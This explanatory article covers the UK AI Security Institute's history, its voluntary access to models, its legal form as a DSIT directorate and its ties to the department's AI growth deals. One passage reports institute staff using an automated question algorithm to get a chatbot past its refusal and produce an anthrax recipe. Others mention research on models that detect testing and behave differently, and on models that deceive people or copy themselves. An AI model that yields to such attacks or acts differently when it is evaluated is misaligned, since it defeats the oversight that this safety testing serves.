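# The UK AI Security Institute and its place in the department responsible for AI growth

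## What the institute is and where it has sat in government

The UK AI Security Institute is a research body inside the British government. Its staff test the most capable AI models, often before release, and study how such models could cause serious harm and what might prevent it. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it took its present name in February 2025. Until July 2026 it was a directorate (a division with no separate legal existence) of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, or DSIT, which also led the government's plans to grow the economy through AI. It is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. The institute describes its mission on its official page as equipping governments "with a scientific understanding of the risks posed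 by advanced AI".

### Testing, research and advice

The institute mainly evaluates AI systems, systematically assessing what they can do and how well their safeguards hold. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government policy paper that set the body up, listed four subjects for the first evaluations. One was abilities that would help an attacker in hacking, chemistry, biology or mass disinformation. The others were effects on society such as bias and manipulation, the strength of a system's own protections, and signs that people could lose control of a system, for instance because it can deceive them or copy itself.

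Much of this work is adversarial. In *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in Malaysia's The Star, a reporter watched four of the institute's experts ask a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax. It refused, so they ran a custom algorithm that sent it thousands of automated questions until it produced a list of equipment and a step-by-step recipe. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The team passes such findings to the developer, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back.

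Other tests measure raw ability. In December 2026 the institute published results for GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, on its most advanced cyber test. Staff had expected to use the test for several months. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, the model solved it in 5 hours and 18 minutes at a cost of about $50. OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public one has tighter safeguards. That is a fair point about the product, but it doesn't change the finding about the model's ability.

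The AI Security Institute tests new models both before and after release. No 10 and DSIT promised this at the launch, as Markson reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (2023). Testing before release gives a developer time to fix faults, while testing afterwards can catch harms that appear only in use. Later testing also covers open-weight models, which the institute can examine without the developer's cooperation because anyone can download them. The institute reports on its website that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

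The institute's researchers also work on better safeguards, alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend) and control (keeping a model in check even where alignment fails). They have published a large study of how chatbots change people's political opinions, and they investigate whether models detect when they are being tested and behave differently as a result. The institute also runs a grants programme for outside researchers, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that becoming a research funder is one of the things that would overstretch its technical staff.

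The institute also advises government, mostly by providing evidence and leaving ministers to draw the conclusions. When it published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, it took care not to present the findings as policy recommendations, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. In November 2026 the institute's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent the prime minister, Andy Burnham, the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which No 10 published the next day. Soon afterwards Burnham told a committee of MPs that the world was nearing "a dangerous tipping point". According to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, he relied on the institute's research, which found that the length of cyber task AI could complete alone had been doubling every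 eight months, and that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months.

### No powers, and access by consent

The institute cannot order anyone to do anything. The UK government stated in the founding paper that the institute "is not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe and would bear no responsibility for decisions to release one. Its evaluations are not pass/fail tests. If the institute finds that a model will help with a bioweapon, it can tell the developer, tell ministers and the security agencies, or publish the finding, but it cannot stop the launch.

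The institute also cannot insist on seeing a model. It depends on voluntary access, which means that developers agree to let it test their models although no law requires them to. In 2023 the leading companies pledged to give "priority access" to the taskforce that preceded the institute, and in the founding paper the government said only that it would seek the same for the new body. By April 2026 the institute had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In return, the institute's staff attack the companies' products and give them the results. The government also argued in 2023 that only governments could run national security evaluations, because these require very sensitive knowledge. Even with access, the researchers do not learn how companies train and build their leading models,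 according to The Star's article.

Testing by consent has a mixed record, which is hard to check from outside. Before the 2024 general election, the Commons committee that scrutinised DSIT found that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the committee wanted the next government to name any company that had refused, since the companies had agreed to such testing at the November 2023 summit. Ministers have been reluctant to name any. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the early access that Google DeepMind had given for Gemini 3. The government replied that it "does not give a running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

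At its best, the arrangement has given Britain access to AI models that few others had. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, it withheld the model from the public because of its hacking abilities. The institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

By September the institute's position looked weaker. It disclosed that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the next version, Mythos 5.1. Politico then reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had reviewed them, and a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The Trump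 administration reversed course in October, according to a Telegraph report relayed by The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

British ministers never confirmed a general loss of access. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, announced in October that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he also said, as reported in The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The episode showed that a developer's willingness may not be enough to secure access, because a foreign government can ask the developer to wait.

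### From taskforce to institute

The institute grew out of a body with a much broader job. On 24 April 2023 Sunak and his Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced an initial £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are large AI systems, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that can serve many purposes. The UK government's press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, mentions safety often, but usually as a means to adoption, because people and businesses would use AI if they could trust it. The taskforce was to spend the money on AI infrastructure and public-service procurement, build "sovereign" national capability, and help direct a separate investment of about £900 million in computing power. Ministers expected the first pilots in public services within six months. They modelled the taskforce on the Covid-19 vaccines taskforce and had it report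 directly to the prime minister and the Technology Secretary.

The Technology Secretary ran DSIT, which Sunak created in early 2023 and which lasted just over three years, according to Times Higher Education's *DSIT's demise need not be a disaster*. It was meant to bring science, research and technology policy together and use them to produce economic growth. Analysts at the Institute for Government, a think tank, recall the ambition of an "institutional production line" running from universities and science into business. After the 2024 election, the new Labour government enlarged the department. Say reports in *Government digital functions move to DSIT* that it took over three Cabinet Office units: the Government Digital Service, the Central Digital and Data Office and the Incubator for AI. This made DSIT responsible for the state's own use of technology as well as for the technology industry.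 From January 2025 it also led the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for AI investment, computing capacity and adoption. Burnham abolished the department in July 2026, and the institute moved to the Cabinet Office under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

In June 2023 Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became the taskforce's chair. He had invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. In a progress report for the AI Security Institute the following year, he recalled that DSIT had employed one AI researcher when he arrived. By the time he wrote the report, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers.

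Under Hogarth, the emphasis moved towards the dangers of AI. On 7 September 2023 the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce, using the usual term for the most advanced models. The UK government's first progress report on the taskforce, *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), describes "a start-up inside government" whose mission was to build a research team able to evaluate risk. Its description of the mission does not mention procurement or pilots. The report also argues that a "neutral third party" has to develop the tests, or AI companies will be assessing their own models, an argument the institute's defenders still use.

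Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023, according to the *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* that Donelan (2023) gave to a House of Lords committee. On 2 November, during the international AI safety summit that Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park, the government published the founding paper, and the taskforce became the institute, with Hogarth still as chair.

The founding paper also divided the taskforce's work. The institute kept the safety research and the evaluations, while the two other parts of the mission, finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening the UK's capabilities in AI, would "remain in DSIT as policy functions". The institute stayed in the department too, although the wording suggests that it was leaving. The government had given testing and promotion to different teams, but both teams still worked for the same Secretary of State.

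The separation had some substance, because a research group that no longer ran pilots or bought AI for public services had less reason to want good news about the technology. But the founding paper still gave the institute a part in growth, saying that by making advanced AI safer, it would "pave the way for increased adoption". In the same paper, ministers wanted evaluations "independent of commercial pressures" but included no similar passage about independence from ministers.

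### Timeline, April 2023 to November 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 April 2023 | Sunak and Donelan announce an initial £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce |
| June 2023 | Ian Hogarth becomes chair |
| 7 September 2023 | The government renames the body the Frontier AI Taskforce |
| 26 October 2023 | Sunak announces the AI Safety Institute |
| 2 November 2023 | The taskforce becomes the institute, within DSIT |
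| July 2024 | DSIT takes over three digital units from the Cabinet Office |
| January 2025 | The government publishes the AI Opportunities Action Plan |
| 14 February 2025 | Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary, renames the institute the AI Security Institute |
| December 2025 | The institute publishes its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* |
| April 2026 | The institute tests Anthropic's Mythos |
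| July 2026 | Burnham becomes prime minister and abolishes DSIT; the institute moves to the Cabinet Office |
| September 2026 | News breaks that the White House has asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute |
| October 2026 | The Trump administration reportedly drops the request; Narayan confirms that testing of the latest models is under way |
| 29 November 2026 | The institute's directors write to Burnham about AI |

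For most of this period, questions to the government about the institute went to a DSIT minister, who also had to promote AI's economic potential. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the Technology Secretary would give the institute statutory powers. Feryal Clark, answering for the department, first called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation", then discussed its economic benefits and the Action Plan (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In a Lords exchange on AI and national security in June 2026, the minister similarly moved within a few sentences from the institute's early access to Anthropic's models to £1.6 billion of investment in British AI (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

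Neither answer is evidence that anyone pressured the testers. There is a reasonable case for having the body that tests AI answer to the minister who promotes it, since the minister answers to Parliament, which makes the testing publicly accountable in a way that a company's own testing is not. Still, the minister giving the account had an interest in how it sounded.

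## What a directorate is and how it differs from an arm's-length body

How far ministers could intervene in the AI Security Institute's work depended on its legal form. The institute's website called it "a directorate" of DSIT, and still did in October 2026, three months after DSIT ceased to exist. A directorate is a division of a government department, usually led by a senior official with the rank of director. It has no legal existence apart from its department, so it cannot own a computer, employ a researcher or sign a contract in its own name. When the institute's directors reached an agreement with an AI company, the legal party on the British side was the government.

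The Cabinet Office, which classifies public bodies, has no category called a directorate. The nearest entry in its *Public Bodies Handbook*, a 2016 guide for departments, is the "office or taskforce". This is a distinct team inside a department. Ministers usually create it for one project, and they don't need legislation to do so. Civil servants run it under the department's ordinary rules. It lacks an executive agency's governance structures and operational autonomy, although some of these teams have a non-executive chair, whom ministers usually appoint. The institute fits this description well, except that the Cabinet Office usually expects such a team to last less than three years, and the UK government founded the institute "for the long-term".

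### The three forms of arm's-length body

An arm's-length body carries out government functions with some independence from ministers in its daily work. The Cabinet Office recognises three forms and tells departments to choose between them based on how much independence the body needs to do its job.

An executive agency has the least freedom. It is legally part of a department but has its own chief executive and a defined set of outputs. The department makes the policy and the agency carries it out. Examples include the DVLA, which licenses drivers, and the Met Office. Governments began creating these agencies in 1988 under a programme called Next Steps (Dennett, 2019, *Arm's length bodies*).

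A non-departmental public body, such as the Environment Agency or the Health and Safety Executive, is outside the department and usually has its own legal personality. Ministers set its strategic framework, but its staff are generally not civil servants. It is usually funded by grant in aid, which it can spend as it chooses within broad limits. The Institute for Government describes these bodies as more independent of ministerial control than executive agencies.

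A non-ministerial department is a government department without its own minister, such as HM Revenue & Customs or the Food Standards Agency. Many regulate or inspect, so they need to be politically impartial. The Cabinet Office rarely considers this form the best choice, partly because of concern that such departments may not be accountable enough to Parliament.

| Form | Separate legal personality | Need for an Act | Who appoints its head | Who sets its budget | Who answers to Parliament | How it can be abolished |
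|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directorate (nearest category: office or taskforce) | No | No | A minister or senior official | The department, out of its own budget | The department's minister | By ministerial decision |
| Executive agency | No | Not usually, though some have one | The minister, through a civil service process | The department, out of its own budget | The department's minister | By government decision, unless an Act protects it |
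| Non-departmental public body | Usually | Not always; a royal charter or company registration can also create one | Ministers appoint the chair and are consulted on the chief executive | The sponsoring department, usually through grant in aid; some can raise a levy | The sponsoring department's minister | Depends on how it came into being; if by an Act, generally through further legislation |
| Non-ministerial department | Usually | Not always; the prime minister usually establishes it | The sponsoring minister usually appoints the board, often after scrutiny by Parliament | Parliament usually votes its money directly | Usually a sponsoring minister; a few report directly | By government decision, or through legislation if an Act created it |

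The last column depends on how each form is created. If ministers created something by decision alone, they can abolish it the same way, but they generally need Parliament to abolish what Parliament created. A department that is considering closing a public body must also consult the Cabinet Office first, according to the government's guidance page *Public bodies*. Even a full department can be abolished quickly, as DSIT was. Peers then asked in the Lords whether the institute would keep up its momentum, Computer Weekly reported.

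A minister nearly always answers to Parliament for a body, whatever its form, so the forms differ least in this respect. A body's distance from ministers affects how much the minister controls, and so how much credit or blame the minister can fairly take for its conduct.

Arm's-length bodies also face scrutiny that directorates do not. An arm's-length body usually produces its own accounts, and the Cabinet Office collects data on it for a public directory. Its department must appoint an independent person to lead any formal review of it. A directorate's spending is reported within the department's accounts, and the department decides whether and how to review the directorate.

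### Distance from ministers and a basis in law

Putting the institute on a statutory footing, which people who want it to be more independent often ask for, might not separate it from ministers. A statutory footing means that an Act of Parliament sets out a body's existence, duties or powers, and an Act can do that while leaving a minister in charge. Whether a body is at arm's length depends on who can give it instructions.

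The government classes the British Council, which promotes British culture and education abroad, as a non-departmental public body. It operates at arm's length, but it exists under a royal charter, a formal grant from the monarch, rather than an Act. Legislation did create the post of Regulator of Community Interest Companies, whose holder oversees companies that trade for a social purpose, but the Cabinet Office lists it among the offices that departments administer internally, and which therefore "do not operate at arm's length to ministers". The regulator is supposed to act apolitically, but this doesn't put the office outside the department.

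In DSIT the institute was protected by neither arm's-length status nor a statutory footing. Arm's-length status alone would have made it harder for a minister to direct its staff day to day, but a later government could still have closed the body or moved it back into a department. If the institute had only a statutory footing, ministers would have needed Parliament's approval to abolish it or remove its duties, but the Secretary of State could still have directed its staff. Parliament could even place a duty to test AI models on the Secretary of State and leave the institute as the directorate that carries it out.

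Neither an Act of Parliament nor arm's-length status deals with ties to industry. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious science, has both. Its chair, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took what the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called a global lobbying role with Anthropic. The committee's chair wrote to the government to object to Clifford's plan to keep both posts. An AI Security Institute at arm's length from ministers could have the same problem with the companies whose models it tests.

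On the Cabinet Office's own test, there was a fair case against making the institute a directorate. The handbook's decision tree directs work towards an arm's-length body if it needs outside technical expertise and political impartiality. The institute certainly needed the expertise. On impartiality, the Cabinet Office's guidance on expert committees recommends the more independent form if people's suspicion of interference by the home department would damage the committee's advice. That guidance is about panels of outside experts, so it applies to the institute only by analogy, but a body that reports on the dangers of a technology its own department promotes is an obvious candidate for such suspicion.

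The main argument for a directorate was speed. Government policy is to create new arm's-length bodies only as a last resort. *The Approvals Process for the Creation of New Arm's Length Bodies* requires a department to get formal approval from Cabinet Office ministers and the Chief Secretary to the Treasury before announcing one. The institute existed a week after Sunak announced it, and he could hardly have set up a non-departmental public body in that time. Secrecy is a weaker argument, because the National Crime Agency also handles sensitive material and is a non-ministerial department.

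### How ministers could steer the institute

A minister can influence a public body through its appointments, funding, work programme or publications. DSIT's ministers had some influence over the institute through all four, though the documents are much clearer about some than others.

#### Appointments

In the founding paper, the UK government kept Hogarth on as chair and said it would soon start looking for a chief executive. It gave the chair no fixed term and no protection against removal. It also kept the taskforce's External Advisory Board, but didn't say who would choose the members or whether they could publish their advice.

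Ministers would have chosen the chair of a non-departmental public body too, but that chair would have had more protection from them afterwards. Such a body has a board and, in most cases, a legal existence apart from the department, whereas the head of a directorate is normally a civil servant whom the department can move to another job. The founding paper also gave Parliament no part in the appointment, although MPs usually question candidates for the board of a non-ministerial department. Ministers kept their control after the move to the Cabinet Office. When Jade Leung became vice-chair in September 2026, the government issued the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) jointly in the names of the department, the prime minister and the AI minister.

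#### Money and pay

The institute's money came from DSIT's estimate, the sum that Parliament approves for the department, rather than from a separate budget voted by Parliament. The Cabinet Office describes this way of funding a body as a sign of "significant departmental control". In 2023 the government promised to maintain the taskforce's annual funding for the rest of the decade, provided the institute continued to show that it needed that much public money. The founding paper does not specify who would judge this, which in practice left the decision with ministers.

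Pay matters because the AI Security Institute recruits from some of the best-paying companies in the world. It calls itself "a startup in government" and points to senior hires from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The phrase describes a way of working and may be a recruitment pitch, but it has no legal meaning. A directorate consists mainly of civil servants, whose grades and salaries are broadly comparable across government. To pay much more, a department would normally need an exemption or a special allowance. Neither the founding paper nor the institute's web page on its organisation mentions an exemption from civil-service pay or hiring rules, but DSIT could have obtained one without publicising it there.

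The founding paper mentions one way around the salary problem, which is for companies to lend staff to the institute. The government was developing plans for this and thanked the companies that had already shown an interest. Under the Cabinet Office's guidance, a secondee's original employer may pay their salary. This is a cheap way to acquire rare skills, but an AI company could end up paying someone who tests AI companies' models. The founding paper has no rule about which tests a secondee may work on.

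#### Choice of work

Ministers set the limits of the institute's work, and its researchers had considerable freedom within them. The UK government wrote in 2023 that the institute would adjust its activities "within the scope of its headline mission". In May 2025 the institute published its own research agenda, which explained which risks it would study and how.

But ministers could change the institute's remit at will. The founding paper included bias among the subjects for early testing, but when Kyle renamed the institute in February 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also gave the institute a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair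 of the Commons committee that scrutinised his department, to tell her about the change. If an Act had listed the institute's subjects, he would have needed to do more than inform her.

#### Publication

The rules are loosest on publication. In the founding paper, the UK government promised that the institute would share its findings with policymakers, companies, other countries and the public, but only "as appropriate". The paper doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate, set a deadline, or require a reason for withholding a finding. The institute needs some discretion, because it should not publish working weapon instructions that its staff have got from a chatbot. But a rule could have allowed for that, for instance by letting the institute withhold dangerous details while requiring it to publish the conclusion.

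The institute has often published quickly, as with Mythos, and sometimes inconveniently for the government. Its disclosure about Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 was awkward for ministers who boast of the government's access. Ministers and their officials still make many of the public statements about the institute's work. After press reports that Anthropic had withheld the model, a Cabinet Office spokesperson assured journalists that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with the company, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. Narayan announced in October that testing was under way, without naming every model under evaluation, as The Indian Express noted.

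Two months later the prime minister, Burnham, decided when the public would read the institute's advice. He read out passages of the directors' letter to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who chair other committees, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. He also asked the institute to publish the letter that afternoon, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Publishing it was surely right. But the letter supported Burnham's case for international rules on AI, so this example doesn't show what happens when a finding embarrasses a minister. If a minister had ever suppressed a finding, the public record would probably not show it.

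This left the institute relying heavily on the good sense of whoever was in office. According to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*, a House of Lords committee had seen a wider version of the problem and called for "enhanced governance measures" in DSIT and the regulators to guard against groupthink and regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they oversee.

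### The Business and Trade Committee's complaint

On 7 September 2026 Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons Business and Trade Committee, wrote to Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's directors. The committee had asked in July to meet the institute because it needed the evidence to finish an inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The date eventually offered fell during the party conference recess, when the MPs would be away. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament," he wrote. He asked for a new date in a week when Parliament was sitting, demanded a reply by 15 September, and copied the letter to Narayan.

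The letter shows that a committee with a legitimate request waited most of the summer for a date, and that the date was useless when it came. MPs had reason to be annoyed. But the letter does not prove that a body inside a department can avoid scrutiny by Parliament. The institute had not refused to meet the MPs, and Byrne did not accuse ministers of blocking the meeting or say who had caused the delay. The cause could have been the institute's own staff, a minister's office or simple confusion. The committee also made its request in the month when the government abolished DSIT and moved the institute to another department, which might explain much of the delay, although Byrne did not mention it.

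The government as a whole was not avoiding the inquiry either. Narayan had appeared before the same committee on 8 July with two other ministers, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). The committee could therefore question the minister responsible for the institute before it could arrange a hearing with the institute itself. Ministers normally answer for a directorate, but this is a poor substitute for hearing from the institute when MPs want to know what the testers found and how sure they are of it.

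A rough comparison suggests that the institute's legal form did not cause the wait. The Treasury Committee, another Commons committee, wrote to the National Cyber Security Centre about frontier AI that summer. Its *Correspondence from the Chair to the National Cyber Security Centre* (2026) is dated 25 June, and the reply, *Correspondence from the National Cyber Security Centre to the Chair* (2026), is dated 16 July, three weeks later. The centre is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and like the institute it is not an independent public body. A letter is easier to produce than a meeting, but the reply shows that a body close to ministers can answer MPs promptly, and arm's-length status would not guarantee a prompt answer.

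### A fault discovered during a negotiation

A hypothetical case shows how a directorate differs from an arm's-length body. Suppose the institute's staff discover that a simple trick gets a company's new model to help a beginner break into hospital computer systems. Ministers are trying to persuade the same company to build a large data centre in Britain. The researchers want to publish their finding in two weeks, but the negotiators need six weeks.

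The case is invented, but its elements are ordinary. In February 2025, DSIT announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow in the same press release that announced the institute's new name and focus. Some delay would also be proper, because the company needs time to repair the fault before criminals read about it. Anyone with a worse motive for delay could use that as a respectable excuse.

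If the institute is a directorate, the Secretary of State can tell the director to delay publishing a finding. The director is an official in the minister's own department, with no independent board to appeal to and, as far as the founding paper shows, no publication rule to cite. The minister might not need to give an order. The press office could suggest a better week for the announcement, or officials could ask for another round of checks. Each step would look like ordinary administration, and the minister could truthfully say that nobody had suppressed anything. The director could protest to the department's most senior civil servant or resign, but neither would make the finding public.

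An executive agency would be in much the same legal position, because it is still part of the department and the minister could still order a delay. But its chief executive would manage it separately, and the department would have to report to Parliament on the agency's targets. If one target were to publish test results within a set number of days, the department would have to report the delay as a failure and an MP could ask about it, which would make it harder for the minister to delay publication privately.

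In a non-departmental public body, the decision would normally belong to the chief executive and the board. The minister could not command its staff as civil servants and would have to rely on persuasion, unless the body's founding documents gave ministers a power to direct it. The minister could still apply pressure, because the department pays the body's grant and ministers appoint the chair, who may want a second term. That pressure would work too slowly to stop a report due in a fortnight, but even unspoken it could make a cautious chair slower to approve the report.

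A non-ministerial department would be even harder to pressure. It has no minister at its head, and its money usually comes directly from Parliament, so the department negotiating over the data centre would not control its budget. A sponsoring minister might still choose the board members and could telephone one of them. However, this independence would also give ministers less power to make the body publish the finding if its leaders decided to withhold it, perhaps to protect their relationship with the company.

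An Act could limit delays in publication under any of these forms. If Parliament required the institute to publish its main conclusions within 30 days unless publication would endanger national security, a minister could not lawfully hold them back for six weeks for the sake of a data centre, even if the institute were a directorate. Without such a duty, even a highly independent body could decide to wait.

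The company could also cause a delay under all four forms, because it lets the institute test its models voluntarily. It need only hint that the institute may not get to test the next model if it publishes over the company's objections. Moving the institute further from ministers would not reduce that threat and might make it worse, since a minister's backing is one of the institute's few sources of leverage in a dispute with a company.

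## One department promoting AI and testing its dangers

From January 2025, DSIT's main AI policy was to get companies to build data centres in Britain. The department also sought partnerships with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all of which let the institute test their models.

### What the Action Plan promised the institute

Soon after Labour won the 2024 election, Kyle commissioned Matt Clifford, a venture capitalist, to write a plan for AI and growth. Ministers published the plan as the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* on 13 January 2025. Its 50 recommendations cover computing power, the use of AI in public services and business, and support for British AI companies. Clifford urged ministers to be "on the side of innovators" and judged that the risks of investing too little in AI were much greater than those of investing too much. He wanted every regulator to report each year on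 how it had enabled AI-driven growth. He suggested that if regulators stayed too cautious, ministers might give a central body the power to license trials of AI products that existing rules would block.

Clifford was much kinder to the institute, which he counted among Britain's existing strengths. Recommendation 23 is that the government should "continue to support and grow" it, so that it could expand its research on testing models, basic safety and society's resilience. He argued that it was the first safety institute to evaluate frontier models before release, that it gave Britain international influence, and that it needed steady investment to keep attracting good researchers. He also wanted ministers to explain quickly how they would regulate frontier models, and to ensure that any such regulation gave priority to preserving the "capability, trust and collaboration" the institute had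 built up.

Two other recommendations mention the institute. In recommendation 20, Clifford cited its hiring as a model for a new government headhunting team, which might recruit more people for the institute. In recommendation 29, he asked for more money for the institute's grants to outside researchers, as part of an effort to develop AI assurance, ways of checking that a system works as its maker claims.

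Ministers agreed to all three. In the UK government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), published the same day, they committed to confirming funding for the institute (AISI) through the coming spending reviews and to seeking extra money for the grants. They also said they would consult on a law covering the most powerful models, and wrote, "The government intends to establish AISI as a statutory body." They listed spring 2025 as the delivery date.

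Clifford and the government valued the institute partly for what it would do for growth, though neither gave it a duty to promote AI or told it to consider investment when it reported results. Clifford placed the recommendation to expand it in a chapter on enabling AI "development and adoption", and ministers described their proposed law as a way to "kickstart growth" as well as to protect the public. Kyle set up an AI Opportunities Unit in DSIT to report to him regularly on progress with the plan. The institute's funding was therefore part of a growth programme that its own minister had to deliver.

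### Growth Zones and the Sovereign AI Fund

The plan's most concrete product was the AI Growth Zone, an area where the government speeds up planning permission and helps data centre builders get electricity. Ministers chose Culham, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, for the first one. They hoped a private partner would build a data centre there, starting at 100 megawatts and possibly growing to 500.

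A year later ministers issued a progress report, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). They had by then named five zones, two in Wales and one in Scotland, which by the government's own figures accounted for £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs. Much of the money was probably still to be spent, because ministers listed moving the zones "from designation to delivery" among the remaining tasks.

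Clifford's last recommendation was to create a unit called UK Sovereign AI, with a mandate to maximise Britain's stake in frontier AI. It could invest in companies, enter joint ventures, and help its partners find sites, data and staff. In exchange, it was to secure an economic return for Britain and some influence over how frontier AI is governed. DSIT set the unit up in 2025. In its first year it gave researchers and start-ups time on public supercomputers and put £8 million into a data set for drug discovery. Ministers scheduled its next phase, the Sovereign AI Fund, for April 2026. The fund had up to £500 million, and its chair was James Wise of the venture capital firm Balderton Capital.

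For comparison, the institute received £240 million in the 2025 spending review, which ministers also counted as progress on the Action Plan. The institute is a research team and doesn't need to buy shares in companies, so the gap between the two sums is weak evidence of the government's priorities.

### Agreements with companies whose models the institute tested

The Sovereign AI Unit also negotiated with the large American developers. On 13 February 2025 Kyle and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025). DSIT announced it the next day, in the same press release as the institute's new name. Meyer (2025) reported the two events together in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*. The timing alone can't show that one was agreed in exchange for the other, though it invites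 that suspicion. Kyle was giving a speech in Munich on the day of the announcement, and ministers often save announcements for a speech.

Kyle and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then signed the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), which both sides published on 21 July. OpenAI (2025) presented it as a partnership to speed up AI adoption and help deliver the Action Plan. In December, Liz Kendall, who had succeeded Kyle, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025). Its full title ends with "and security", a phrase missing from the titles of the other two memorandums.

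| Company | Date | Growth terms | Safety terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed 13 February 2025, published 14 February | Explore AI tools that help people find government information and services; look at uses in science; help secure the AI supply chain; support start-ups and universities; use Anthropic's data on how people use AI in the economy | Continue research with the institute on what AI systems can do and their security risks, and work together to reduce those risks |
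| OpenAI | Published 21 July 2025 | Find uses for advanced models in government and business, possibly including justice, defence and education; explore taking part in AI Growth Zones | Work with the government to understand and reduce risks, which may include a new programme for sharing technical information with the institute and joint safety research |
| Google DeepMind | Published 11 December 2025, for 36 months | Explore a version of Gemini for government; seek to develop another based on England's national curriculum; give British scientists priority access to its research tools; support automated laboratories | Give the institute priority technical access to frontier models; exchange more technical information with it; carry out joint research |

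The growth terms take up more of every deal, but the safety terms did not shrink over successive deals. Anthropic agreed to continue work it was already doing with the institute, while Google DeepMind promised priority access to its models. Google DeepMind also made a separate research agreement with the institute that December. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) describes planned joint work on ways to monitor a model's written reasoning, the harm a model can do to people's wellbeing even when it follows instructions correctly, and AI's effects on the economy. The agreement suggests that the department was not trading away its testing for investment.

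However, the testing was now part of a wider partnership. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* called the research agreement an important part of DSIT's broader partnership with the company. If the institute and Google DeepMind disagreed over a test result, they would do so within a partnership that also covered schools, laboratories and government software.

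All three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding. None restricts what the institute may publish or protects its freedom to publish. The Google DeepMind agreement does address the conflict that could arise from DSIT being both the company's partner and its customer. Under its terms, taking part neither helps nor harms the company in competitions for public contracts, and neither side intends to do anything that might create an "organisational conflict of interest" in future procurement. The agreement has no similar clause about the department being both the company's partner and its tester.

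DSIT soon became a customer. It chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website, starting with advice for people looking for work. In March 2026 Narayan answered a parliamentary question about the three memoranda. In a short reply, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, he mentioned the assistant, OpenAI's work with the Ministry of Justice and the institute's research with the same companies into serious risks.

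### People with two jobs

The same people also worked on both promoting AI and testing its dangers. Jade Leung was the institute's chief technology officer when Keir Starmer, then prime minister, made her his AI adviser in August 2025. According to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025), she would help Britain benefit from very powerful AI and prepare for its impacts. She would report to both the prime minister and the Technology Secretary, and divide her time between No 10 and the institute. Markson reported in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (2025) that she had earlier been governance lead at OpenAI.

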